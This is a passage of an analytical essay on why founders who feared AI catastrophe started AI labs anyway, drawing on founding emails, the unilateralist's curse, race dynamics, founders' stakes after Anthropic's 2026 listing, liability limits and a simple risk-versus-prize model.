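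Quoting only striking remarks distorts the evidence on how much risk AI leaders tolerate more than the evidence on how much risk they perceive. Musk, Amodei and Altman have all spoken of extinction or civilisational disaster several times over several years, including in signed statements, interviews and essays where they had time to choose their words. The case that any of them enjoys the gamble depends on a few unscripted sentences, mainly Altman's on a conference stage and Musk's at a product launch. Nobody has asked them to choose between a certain outcome and a bet with known odds in an experiment like the one Koudstaal and colleagues ran with Dutch entrepreneurs. Until someone does, evidence of their reasons for going ahead has to come from what they did, including how they came to found these companies.

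## Why did people who feared AI catastrophe found AI companies?

Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in December 2015 to build superhuman machine intelligence, ten months after calling it probably the greatest threat to humanity. The founders of DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence also warned of the danger, either before they started their companies or soon afterwards. Some of their reasons are recorded in emails and essays from the time. These are better evidence than recollections in later interviews, although most of the writers were also trying to persuade somebody.

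### DeepMind and the terms it sought from Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. In the 2011 interview in which he guessed at the odds of extinction, Legg also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. The interviewer asked whether researchers should learn to make AI provably safe before building it. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could make a system safe without understanding how it would work. He also feared that by the time most researchers took the danger seriously, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

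TIME reports that Legg also told job applicants how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it posed, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim said that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future, but she still became DeepMind's chief operating officer. Legg's frankness probably affected who joined, because applicants who found the danger unacceptable could go elsewhere.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $500 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up a board to guard against abuse of the technology. Suleyman pressed hardest for it, according to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Futurism, summarising an article in the magazine 1843, describes a board that Hassabis and his original team, rather than Google, would control. The founders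 apparently expected that Google might one day want something unsafe, and they tried to keep the power to refuse.

It is unclear how much power they kept. The Guardian repeatedly asked DeepMind and Google for details of the board and received one answer on the record. In January 2016 Hassabis said the board was internal, its discussions were confidential and it was "progressing very well". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for more independence.

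### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Elon Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself and failed. He had also quarrelled with Larry Page over whether it mattered if machines replaced people. According to an account quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, Musk told Page that the machines would destroy humanity. If Musk understood Page correctly, he had good reason to care who owned the leading lab.

On 25 May 2015, Altman sent Musk a proposal that addressed this fear. The email is the first in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could stop developing AI and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might attract many of the 50 or so best researchers. A non-profit would hold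 the technology for the world, and the staff would earn what people make at a successful startup.

A month later Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. He proposed several safeguards that year. Five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and Altman, would govern the organisation. The researchers' financial reward would not depend on what they built, which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. A safety board, starting with Altman and Musk, would hold a "second key" for releases. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the directors to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

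Someone who simply enjoyed the gamble would have had little reason to design such checks. But the checks also helped win over Musk, and they left the final decision largely with the people proposing to build the technology.

OpenAI's founders measured themselves against rivals from the beginning. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending and wanted to announce $1 billion. By OpenAI's account, Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million in the end, while other donors together gave it over $90 million. On launch day in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the whole team large counteroffers, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk told the new staff that their competitors outgunned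 them "by a ridiculous margin" and added, "I like the odds." He sounds like he enjoyed the gamble, but he was also encouraging a small team on its first day.

In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress". He guessed that its chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and said he had always found it better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. That rule works well for an ordinary business, but in a dangerous race, anyone who overestimates how close a rival is will also overestimate the need to join. Tom's Hardware judges that DeepMind's success was probably a major reason for OpenAI's founding, and Musk's emails support this.

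Several of OpenAI's early staff gave up money to join. Brockman wrote in an email that the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some stock in Y Combinator, whereas Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one member, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Salary therefore can't explain why they chose OpenAI, although founders' equity at several AI companies later became worth far more.

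Less than a month after OpenAI launched, someone warned Musk that publishing AI openly, as the company had promised, might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that it would make sense to share less as powerful AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup." Brockman drafted a similar answer for Wired in March, so the founders didn't hide this view entirely. But the need to win researchers from rivals was already influencing a decision that they knew affected safety.

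### What the trial revealed

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued the company, claiming that Altman and Brockman had "stole[n] a charity" by using his gifts to a non-profit to enrich themselves through a business. OpenAI answered that he was trying to help his own company, xAI. In May 2026 the jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. The verdict therefore did not settle which side was right about the other's motives.

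In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit version of OpenAI, Sutskever wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." In the message, one of the exhibits Tech Emails has collected, he objected that Musk's terms could let Musk become such a dictator himself. Musk also wanted to be chief executive, a post that went to Altman.

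OpenAI's founders started it to keep AGI out of one man's hands, but less than two years later they were arguing over which of them would control it. All of them may have sincerely feared catastrophe. People who trust themselves more than they trust others will see their own control as a safety measure, and outsiders will find it very hard to distinguish this from ambition.

### Anthropic's case for building what it feared

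EA Crux Project's *Anthropic* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei led a group of OpenAI researchers who left to found Anthropic in January 2021. Dario Amodei told Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and it was better to gather people he trusted and pursue his own. He denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason he left.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest argument any of these companies has published for its own existence. Anthropic thought that AI might match people at most intellectual work within a decade, that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave reliably, and that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy systems they couldn't trust. It concluded that someone who put safety first had to work on the most capable models.

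Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on large models. Some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as having a model criticise its own answers against written principles, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how each method changes as models grow. And if large models will be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing proof. Outsiders who can only send questions to a model can't do all of this research, because studying how a model works inside requires access to the model itself.

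The company admitted that this put it in a difficult position. Research motivated by safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It also admitted that working on AI might have biased its views.

Anthropic planned for three possibilities. If safety turned out to be easy, its work would mainly bring the benefits sooner. If safety was difficult but possible, it would find methods and spread them. If safety was practically impossible, it would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop development. The last plan would be hard to carry out because, by Anthropic's own account, the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and the worst situation might look like the best one until very powerful systems existed. The company would then have to recognise, against its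 own commercial interest, that its central project was hopeless.

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, later argued in *The Checklist* (2024) that a shortage of computing power, a failed training run or a missed technical breakthrough would each threaten the company's safety work, because that work depends on frontier technology. This follows from the original argument, but it makes the argument hard to limit, because anything that helps Anthropic compete can count as helping safety.

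### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He registered X.AI in Nevada the same month and announced the company in July. He may have wanted everyone to stop and meant to compete only if they didn't, or he may have wanted time to catch up. He later said that fear of making "Terminator real" had slowed him down before he decided to take part.

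Musk's idea of safety was also unusual. He argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. But people find many animals interesting and have still destroyed their habitats. Musk has not publicly offered anything like Anthropic's list of problems and methods.

Sutskever took nearly the opposite approach when he left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He hoped to protect the company from commercial pressure by selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. He had told The Guardian, in remarks quoted in If Anyone Builds It, that without correct programming natural selection would favour AI systems that put their own survival first. His company still planned to improve its systems' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.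 Avoiding product launches removes one reason to hurry, but it also gives outsiders less chance to find faults in weaker systems. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually.

### The argument these founders share

The founders' combined case for starting a company is that powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it, and that whoever builds it first will have great influence over what happens next. They believe they would be more careful than the people likely to get there otherwise. They also believe that making AI safe requires research on frontier models, so they have to build them. Someone terrified of AI could accept this argument without any love of risk, but each premise is a factual claim that could be wrong.

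Someone else may well build advanced AI if a given founder doesn't, but Altman could only guess this in 2015, and each new AI company since then has made it more likely.

Being first matters more the longer a lead lasts. DeepMind seemed far ahead when Musk was worrying about it, but OpenAI reached a mass audience first, in 2022, and several companies now compete closely. So far, being early has not given anybody lasting control. It still might if AI began to improve itself so quickly that rivals could not catch up.

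The founders' claim to be more careful than others is the hardest to accept from all of them at once. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, whose own founders had negotiated for an ethics board. The Amodeis, and later Sutskever, then left OpenAI to develop AI more safely. At most one company can be the most careful, but several could be more careful than the average rival, which is all the argument requires.

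Anthropic's argument about frontier models seems the strongest, but it establishes only that safety researchers need access to them. Researchers can get that access by working at an existing company, or if governments require companies to admit them. To justify starting a new company, a founder also has to show that existing companies would ignore or obstruct the work.

Even if all four premises are true, a founder must consider how the new company will change everyone else's behaviour. Suppose Google, left alone, would build AGI with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while a new company would run a 10 percent risk and have a 30 percent chance of finishing first. If nothing else changed, the new company's entry would reduce the overall risk to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20, or 17 percent. But if the extra competition made both companies hurry, and this added more than three percentage points to each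 one's risk, the overall risk would be higher than if the new company had stayed out.

The margin shrinks quickly if the founders are too optimistic. If their real chance of finishing first is 15 percent and their care removes only five percentage points of risk, their entry lowers the risk by 0.15 × 5, or 0.75 of a percentage point. If they overestimated both figures by a factor of two, they overestimated the benefit by a factor of four.

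### The unilateralist's curse

Founders can make a mistake even if all of them are unselfish, because the most optimistic teams are the ones that go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this problem with several groups. Each group estimates an action's value to the world, with some random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is positive.

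Suppose ten groups are each considering founding another AI company, which would in fact cause one unit of harm. Their estimates of its value are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one. A group goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than one unit, which has a probability of about 16 percent. Each group therefore holds back with a probability of 0.841. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 82 percent.

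The table shows how this chance grows with the number of groups, and how small it would be if the groups averaged their estimates and acted only when the average was positive.

| Groups considering it | At least one goes ahead alone | The average estimate is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | Less than 0.1% |
| 20 | 97% | Less than 0.001% |

The groups that go ahead in this example believe, on average, that their company will do about half a unit of good. An observer who met only these founders would see optimists and might wrongly conclude that the industry attracts risk-tolerant people.

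Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding below their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues recommend similar restraint to anyone who could act alone. In one version of their model, each of four groups should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit at more than one unit. In the example above, this rule would reduce the chance that any of them founds a harmful company from about 50 percent to 9 percent. Groups can also share their evidence or agree to follow the majority.

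Joseph Rotblat's story resembles those of the AI founders. In 1939 the Polish physicist realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

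The unilateralist's curse doesn't prove that founding these companies was a mistake. If the true value of founding one is positive, the most hopeful group does no harm by acting. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, which founders who claim to be more careful deny. The founders knew one another and had read many of the same books, so their errors were not independent. Shared errors make it less likely that anyone enters but more likely that several enter together.

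*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that people acting alone have often benefited the world. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of nuclear attack to be false. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule against acting alone might have done more harm than good in the past, because institutions already held mavericks back. That defence is weaker for AI founders than for Semmelweis, because his colleagues rejected him, while investors have offered AI founders billions of dollars.

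If Anyone Builds It, by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives some evidence that the founders were the more hopeful people. It says that some people in 2015 already thought making superintelligence safe could be as hard as launching a rocket, and that none of them founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they talked to many of the future heads of AI companies, and that nearly all had heard the arguments that the technology would be lethal. They are campaigners recalling people who disagreed with them, but their account fits what the curse predicts, because people who found those arguments convincing would have stayed out.

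### Did each new company speed up the race?

The most serious charge against safety-minded founders is that they created the race they wanted to make safer. The OpenAI emails contain an early example of how this could happen without either side being careless. Altman and Musk started a laboratory because they feared DeepMind, DeepMind prepared to compete for the researchers, and both sides had to offer more money.

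Anthropic's first model is a more troubling case because the company held back, yet its existence as a capable laboratory was enough to worry a rival. Anthropic trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to the review of Mallaby's book, OpenAI then rushed out ChatGPT in response to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime."

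Some of Anthropic's founders had also helped start the race before they left OpenAI. They measured how models improve with size and worked on GPT-3, a very large language model that applied the finding. Anthropic says one motive was to build systems that could read and write, so that researchers could experiment with AI that engaged with human values. Other companies learned from this work how to make more powerful models.

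People who warned about AI without building it may also have contributed to the founding of AI companies. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, because he had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but a warning that AI could be the most powerful technology ever built will also attract people who want to build it.

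In a note titled *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak objects that the company's essay hardly discusses incentives. He writes that its founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that a company that claims it will resist should explain how. He also asks why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research.

Anthropic has offered partial answers. It generally doesn't publish work that makes models more capable, and it released Claude in 2023 only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Later that year, it committed to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. But Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic changed the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is the pressure Matuschak described.

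Altman answers the charge of racing by arguing that starting early can be safer. In a February 2023 essay, he wrote that if companies waited while computing power built up, AI might later improve in one sudden jump, whereas gradual progress gives society time to adapt. Rohin Shah's optimism also depended on gradual progress. The argument justifies releasing weak systems early more easily than it justifies spending ever larger sums on stronger ones, because new data centres add to the stock of computing power that could make a sudden jump possible.

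Somebody would probably have built systems like ChatGPT eventually, even without OpenAI and Anthropic. Google was already spending heavily on AI in 2015, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. OpenAI and Anthropic probably made such systems arrive sooner, though nobody can say whether by months or by years. Founders can argue that the head of a leading company will be heard when calling for the whole industry to slow down, as Amodei was in September 2026. Critics can answer that he was asking for relief from a race his own company had joined.

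### Risk, optimism, ambition or a defensible bet?

The founding documents show little sign that the founders enjoyed risking catastrophe. Musk liked the odds of beating Google, which is a taste for competition like that of the Chinese chief executives in Holm and colleagues' experiment. DeepMind's founders and Altman sought safeguards, as one would expect of people who wanted to avoid disaster. The founders accepted a risk that most people would find appalling, but they generally believed they were reducing it.

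The founders' optimism about their own control fits the evidence better. Each group thought it could be trusted with AI when others could not, and kept that belief after seeing earlier groups fall out with their owners, donors or colleagues. The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of many people who can each act alone is the most likely to act, explains part of this without assuming any flaw of character. But a founder who knew about the curse could have asked why so many equally worried people had decided against starting a company, and no founder asks this in the emails.

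Ambition is harder to measure because an ambitious founder would act the same way as one who believed a careful developer should build AGI first. One test is whether a founder would step aside for a rival who was careful enough. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. It has never announced that a rival qualified, and other leading companies haven't stood aside for one another either. Perhaps none of them deserves such trust, but we would see the same behavior if the founders wanted to be first.

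Founding a company was a better bet for some of these founders than for others. DeepMind's founders started when there was little race to speed up, and OpenAI's could reasonably worry that one company would own the technology. Anthropic gave the most careful argument and admitted the argument's main weakness, but it added a competitor when at least two well-funded laboratories already existed. Musk's case for xAI is the weakest, since it rests on the belief that AI was coming anyway and on an untested theory of why a curious machine would spare humanity.

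These bets all depend on facts that could change, and a founder who made one in good faith should be willing to withdraw it. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he decided he had been wrong about Germany. Amodei and Sutskever also left projects they had lost confidence in, but both then started another.

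## What do AI founders gain if they win and lose if they fail?

The prospectus Anthropic published before it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 is the best record of what the founders of a frontier AI company stand to gain. AI leaders differ widely in how convex their payoffs are, meaning how steeply they gain from success and how little they lose from failure.

### What Anthropic's founders own

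According to Sloan, in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*, each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 1.3 percent of the company, counting shares that could be issued through options and similar commitments. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, each had a fortune of about $24 billion. Investors had valued the whole company at $461 million in 2021. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering and may have to wait up to a year to sell more.

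Those sales were small compared with the shares the founders kept. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei sold 3.4 million of his 240.6 million shares, or 1.4 percent. If the share price fell by a tenth, he would lose about $2.3 billion on paper, eight times what he made from selling shares in the offering. An accident that frightened customers could easily cause such a fall, so his shares give him a financial reason to avoid one.

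All seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to philanthropy, but the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. A founder who kept the pledge would have about $4.8 billion left. The pledge doesn't necessarily make a founder more cautious with money, because a charity might use a second $10 billion almost as well as the first, whereas a person spending on herself would get much less from the second. A donor who cares only about the total she gives away may therefore accept more financial risk than someone who keeps everything, which is a mild form of Bankman-Fried's reasoning.

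The founders also have far more voting power than their shares would normally give them. Through a company called Founder LLC, they hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. They keep this power as long as they together hold at least 2 percent of the ordinary voting shares they owned at the listing, so they could sell almost all of those shares and still outvote the public.

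But Anthropic's founders don't fully control the board. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The founders' special share also lapses, after a transition period, if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC.

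Thousands of employees also have a stake in the share price. According to Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and staff held options and other equity worth over $270 billion at the end of the first day of trading. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, employees with much less money at stake helped bring him back. A chief executive who wanted to stop a profitable project for safety reasons might face similar resistance.

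### How other leaders' stakes compare

The table shows what some other leaders hold, with the date of each figure.

| Leader | Financial stake | Control of votes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Nearly $30 billion | A non-profit controls the company | May 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No direct stake, by his own account | A non-profit controls the company | May 2023 |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | About 40 percent of SpaceX, over $800 billion | More than 80 percent | June 2026 |
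| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13 percent | About 60 percent | 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Pay as a Google employee | No control | 2026 |

Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed a stake worth nearly $30 billion while testifying in Musk's lawsuit. He said he had put none of his own money into OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He received the stake in 2018, when few people could have known it would be worth so much. Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer confronted him with a 2017 journal entry in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman answered that pay was "secondary to the mission". The entry shows that he thought about getting rich, but not that money determined what he did.

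Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and later acknowledged a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund. Nobody can yet check the leaders' holdings against a public prospectus, because OpenAI filed its listing papers confidentially in June 2026 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Brockman has since said the company could be ready to list in 2027 (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*, 2026).

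Altman could still profit indirectly. He left the board of Helion, a fusion company he invested in, in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. In 2017, he gave Brockman a share, then worth $10 million, of his family office, the firm that manages his personal investments. Musk's financial manager warned that this would increase Brockman's loyalty to Altman. But a huge shareholding in OpenAI can't explain any excessive risks Altman takes there unless he acquires one.

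Musk has by far the largest stake, although AI accounts for only part of it. SpaceX merged with xAI in early 2026, and its stock market listing that June made him the first trillionaire (Zahn, 2026, *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk the first-ever trillionaire*). *SpaceX's stock market debut makes Musk a trillionaire* (Anews, 2026) put his SpaceX shares alone at more than $800 billion. SpaceX makes its money from satellites and loses money on AI, so Musk would still be extraordinarily rich if xAI's chatbot, Grok, failed completely.

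One of Elon Musk's rewards is a nearly pure example of a convex payoff. SpaceX has promised him about a billion more shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it settles a million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* (2026). The shares would be worth roughly $500 billion at that valuation, but he gets none of them if the company falls short. Success in AI could help SpaceX reach the valuation, but the company would still have to settle a million people on Mars.

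Musk also gains when a competitor does well. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years, or $45 billion in total, to use its computing power. SpaceX would probably not receive that total if Anthropic collapsed. In a true winner-take-all tournament, Musk would get almost nothing if Anthropic won.

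Zuckerberg's shares in Meta carry ten votes each, so he can outvote all the other shareholders with a small part of the company's stock. His wealth depends mostly on advertising, which would survive if Meta's AI models never caught up. Hassabis, by contrast, was paid for his stake in DeepMind when Google bought it, and now works for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which doesn't publish his pay. Neither he nor Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, controls the company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes.

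### Control, fame and influence

Altman's and Hassabis's positions suggest that money isn't the only prize. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Amodei hopes Anthropic's size will help him influence the industry's direction. He and Altman have since addressed the UN Security Council, and Hassabis has shared a Nobel prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins, attention that wealth alone rarely brings.

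Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the Musk trial was a reminder that AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures" and their rivalries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. In a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic justifies its founders' special share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founders who believe this about themselves will value control for what they can do with it, and think the world is worse off if they lose it.

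Founders can't save up influence the way they can money. If Anthropic failed, Amodei would keep the $280 million from his share sale, but governments would have much less reason to ask his opinion. Influence also depends on how a company compares with its rivals. A founder with $24 billion loses no money when someone else has $30 billion, but can set the industry's standards only if other companies pay attention.

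### What founders keep if the company fails

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose the value of their shares but don't have to pay the company's debts. Anthropic has contracts to buy more than $600 billion of computing capacity, according to International Business Times. If the company collapsed, its suppliers would lose whatever it couldn't pay them. They normally couldn't demand the money from the founders, although courts can hold people responsible for their own wrongdoing.

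Founders also receive salaries, and many can sell shares long before a company succeeds or fails. Dario and Daniela Amodei each had an annual salary of $600,000 in early 2025 and $1.38 million from July 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026). If they lose their jobs in specified circumstances, their agreements provide up to two years' salary, about $2.8 million each. Both sold shares privately in June 2025 and April 2026. In the 2025 sale, Anthropic let long-serving staff sell up to a fifth of their shares, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

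Each Anthropic founder took out $280 million in the listing, so their severance is almost irrelevant and the company's failure could no longer ruin them financially. Most of the founders in Hall and Woodward's study ended up with no such cushion.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Making companies pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to prevent it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), economist Steven Shavell explained that this incentive is too weak when the harm could exceed a company's assets. The company would lose no more from an accident that cost ten times what it is worth than from one that cost exactly what it is worth, so it spends too little on precautions and takes on too many dangerous activities.

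Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that does $20 trillion of harm to other people. A $1.5 billion precaution that halved the chance would reduce the expected harm from $20 billion to $10 billion, so it would easily be worth the money. But even if the law made the company pay for any harm it caused, it could lose only the $2 trillion it is worth. The precaution would therefore reduce the company's own expected loss by $1 billion, which is less than the precaution costs, so the company would be better off financially doing nothing.

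Shavell found that the problem is smaller if a company is liable only when it has been careless. In this example, a company that took the precaution would then owe nothing even if the accident happened, so the precaution would save it the full $2 billion of expected losses and be worth buying. But courts would have to know which precautions to require, which is difficult for advanced AI because the companies themselves don't agree on what would make it safe.

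Insurance could help, since an insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the company and charge more if it is careless. However, a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to buy full insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

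Liability still matters for smaller disasters, because a large company can pay for them and its owners bear the loss. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue. The threat of liability also grows as a company succeeds. Anthropic couldn't have paid for even a $1 billion accident in 2021, but it had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026.

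The $2 trillion example still overstates how much victims could collect, because a disaster that large would probably destroy most of the company's market value before any court reached a judgment. Victims would also have no claim on money that innocent shareholders had already taken out. Extinction would leave no victims to sue, so the only personal deterrent for founders would be the prospect of their own deaths.

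### How success and selling shares change the payoff

When investors valued Anthropic at $461 million, its founders had relatively little to lose and an enormous amount to gain. Now each of them could gain or lose tens of billions of dollars on the same shares. Because they have so much more to lose, their payoff from ordinary business risks has become much less convex.

The change also affects employees with options. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, so it becomes worthless if the share price falls below that level, but its value can't fall any further. Anthropic's staff can buy at an average of $2.91, so each option was worth about $94 at the first close. If the share price halved, each would be worth about $46, so the options would offer little protection against the fall.

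The founders have less left to gain if investors have already priced in their success. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the prospectus effectively put the company's potential market at $40 trillion, based on the value of the work that knowledge workers did in 2025. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford University's business school, told Cameron that Anthropic's valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything." If he is right, Anthropic's shares have more room to fall than to rise, which gives the founders a financial reason to protect what they have.

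Selling shares reduces a founder's financial reward for gambling. Suppose she has $24 billion in shares, and a plan has an even chance of doubling the company's value or making it worthless. If she keeps all her shares, she will end up with $48 billion or nothing. If she sells half first, she will end up with $36 billion or $12 billion. Selling halves what she gains by winning, and she already has a secure fortune.

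Selling also halves what she loses if the plan fails, so it weakens her financial reasons both to be cautious and to gamble. Once a founder has put billions aside, her decisions probably depend more on what she wants for the world, how much she enjoys winning and how much she fears dying. Anthropic's founders could put that much aside without giving up their power, because they need to keep only 2% of their combined shares to retain their special votes.

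## How can a private prize outweigh a shared catastrophe?

A founder who has sold enough shares to be secure for life still has to weigh the chance of winning against the chance of dying. A simple model shows how highly she would have to value her life for the risk of dying to hold her back, and why the public would want her to hold back much sooner.

### The developer's sum and society's sum

Suppose a developer could release a model before finishing its safety tests. This shortcut would raise her company's chance of winning by *a* and the chance of an AI catastrophe by *b*. Her private prize, P, is how much better off she would be if her company won than if a rival did. Her private loss, L, is how much worse off she would be if a catastrophe killed her. If she considers only herself, she takes the shortcut when

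*a* × P > *b* × L

Suppose the shortcut adds 10 percentage points to her chance of winning and one point to the chance of catastrophe. On average she gains 0.10 × P and loses 0.01 × L, so she declines only if her survival is worth more than ten times the prize to her. That threshold falls to twice the prize if the shortcut adds five points of risk, and rises to 100 times the prize if it adds a tenth of a point. Her wish to live is therefore more likely to stop her from taking one large risk than many small ones, even though twenty separate one-point risks add up to an 18 percent chance of catastrophe.

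The calculation for society has the same form, but the loss is everyone's life and the gain is how much better off everyone would be if this company won instead of another. That gain may be very small even when the private prize is enormous, because most of the prize would only move from one company's owners to another's, and customers would get similar products either way.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones values an American life at $10 million in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). By that measure, a one-percentage-point risk of death costs each person $100,000, more than the American economy produces per person in a year. A shortcut that added this risk would cost 340 million Americans $34 trillion. If it also raised a company's chance of winning by ten percentage points, it would be worth taking only if that company's victory, rather than a rival's,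 were worth more than $340 trillion to Americans. This calculation leaves out the rest of the world.

Jones also calculated how much a society of purely selfish people should spend on reducing the risk from AI. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the danger and how well spending would reduce it. The best amount was nothing in a third of the simulations, but it averaged about 8 percent of national income across all of them. For comparison, he estimates that measures against Covid, which posed a 0.3 percent risk of death, cost 4 percent of national income. An AI company has much less reason to spend, because it would pay the whole cost of its precautions while other people got almost all the benefit.

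### Gambling with borrowed money

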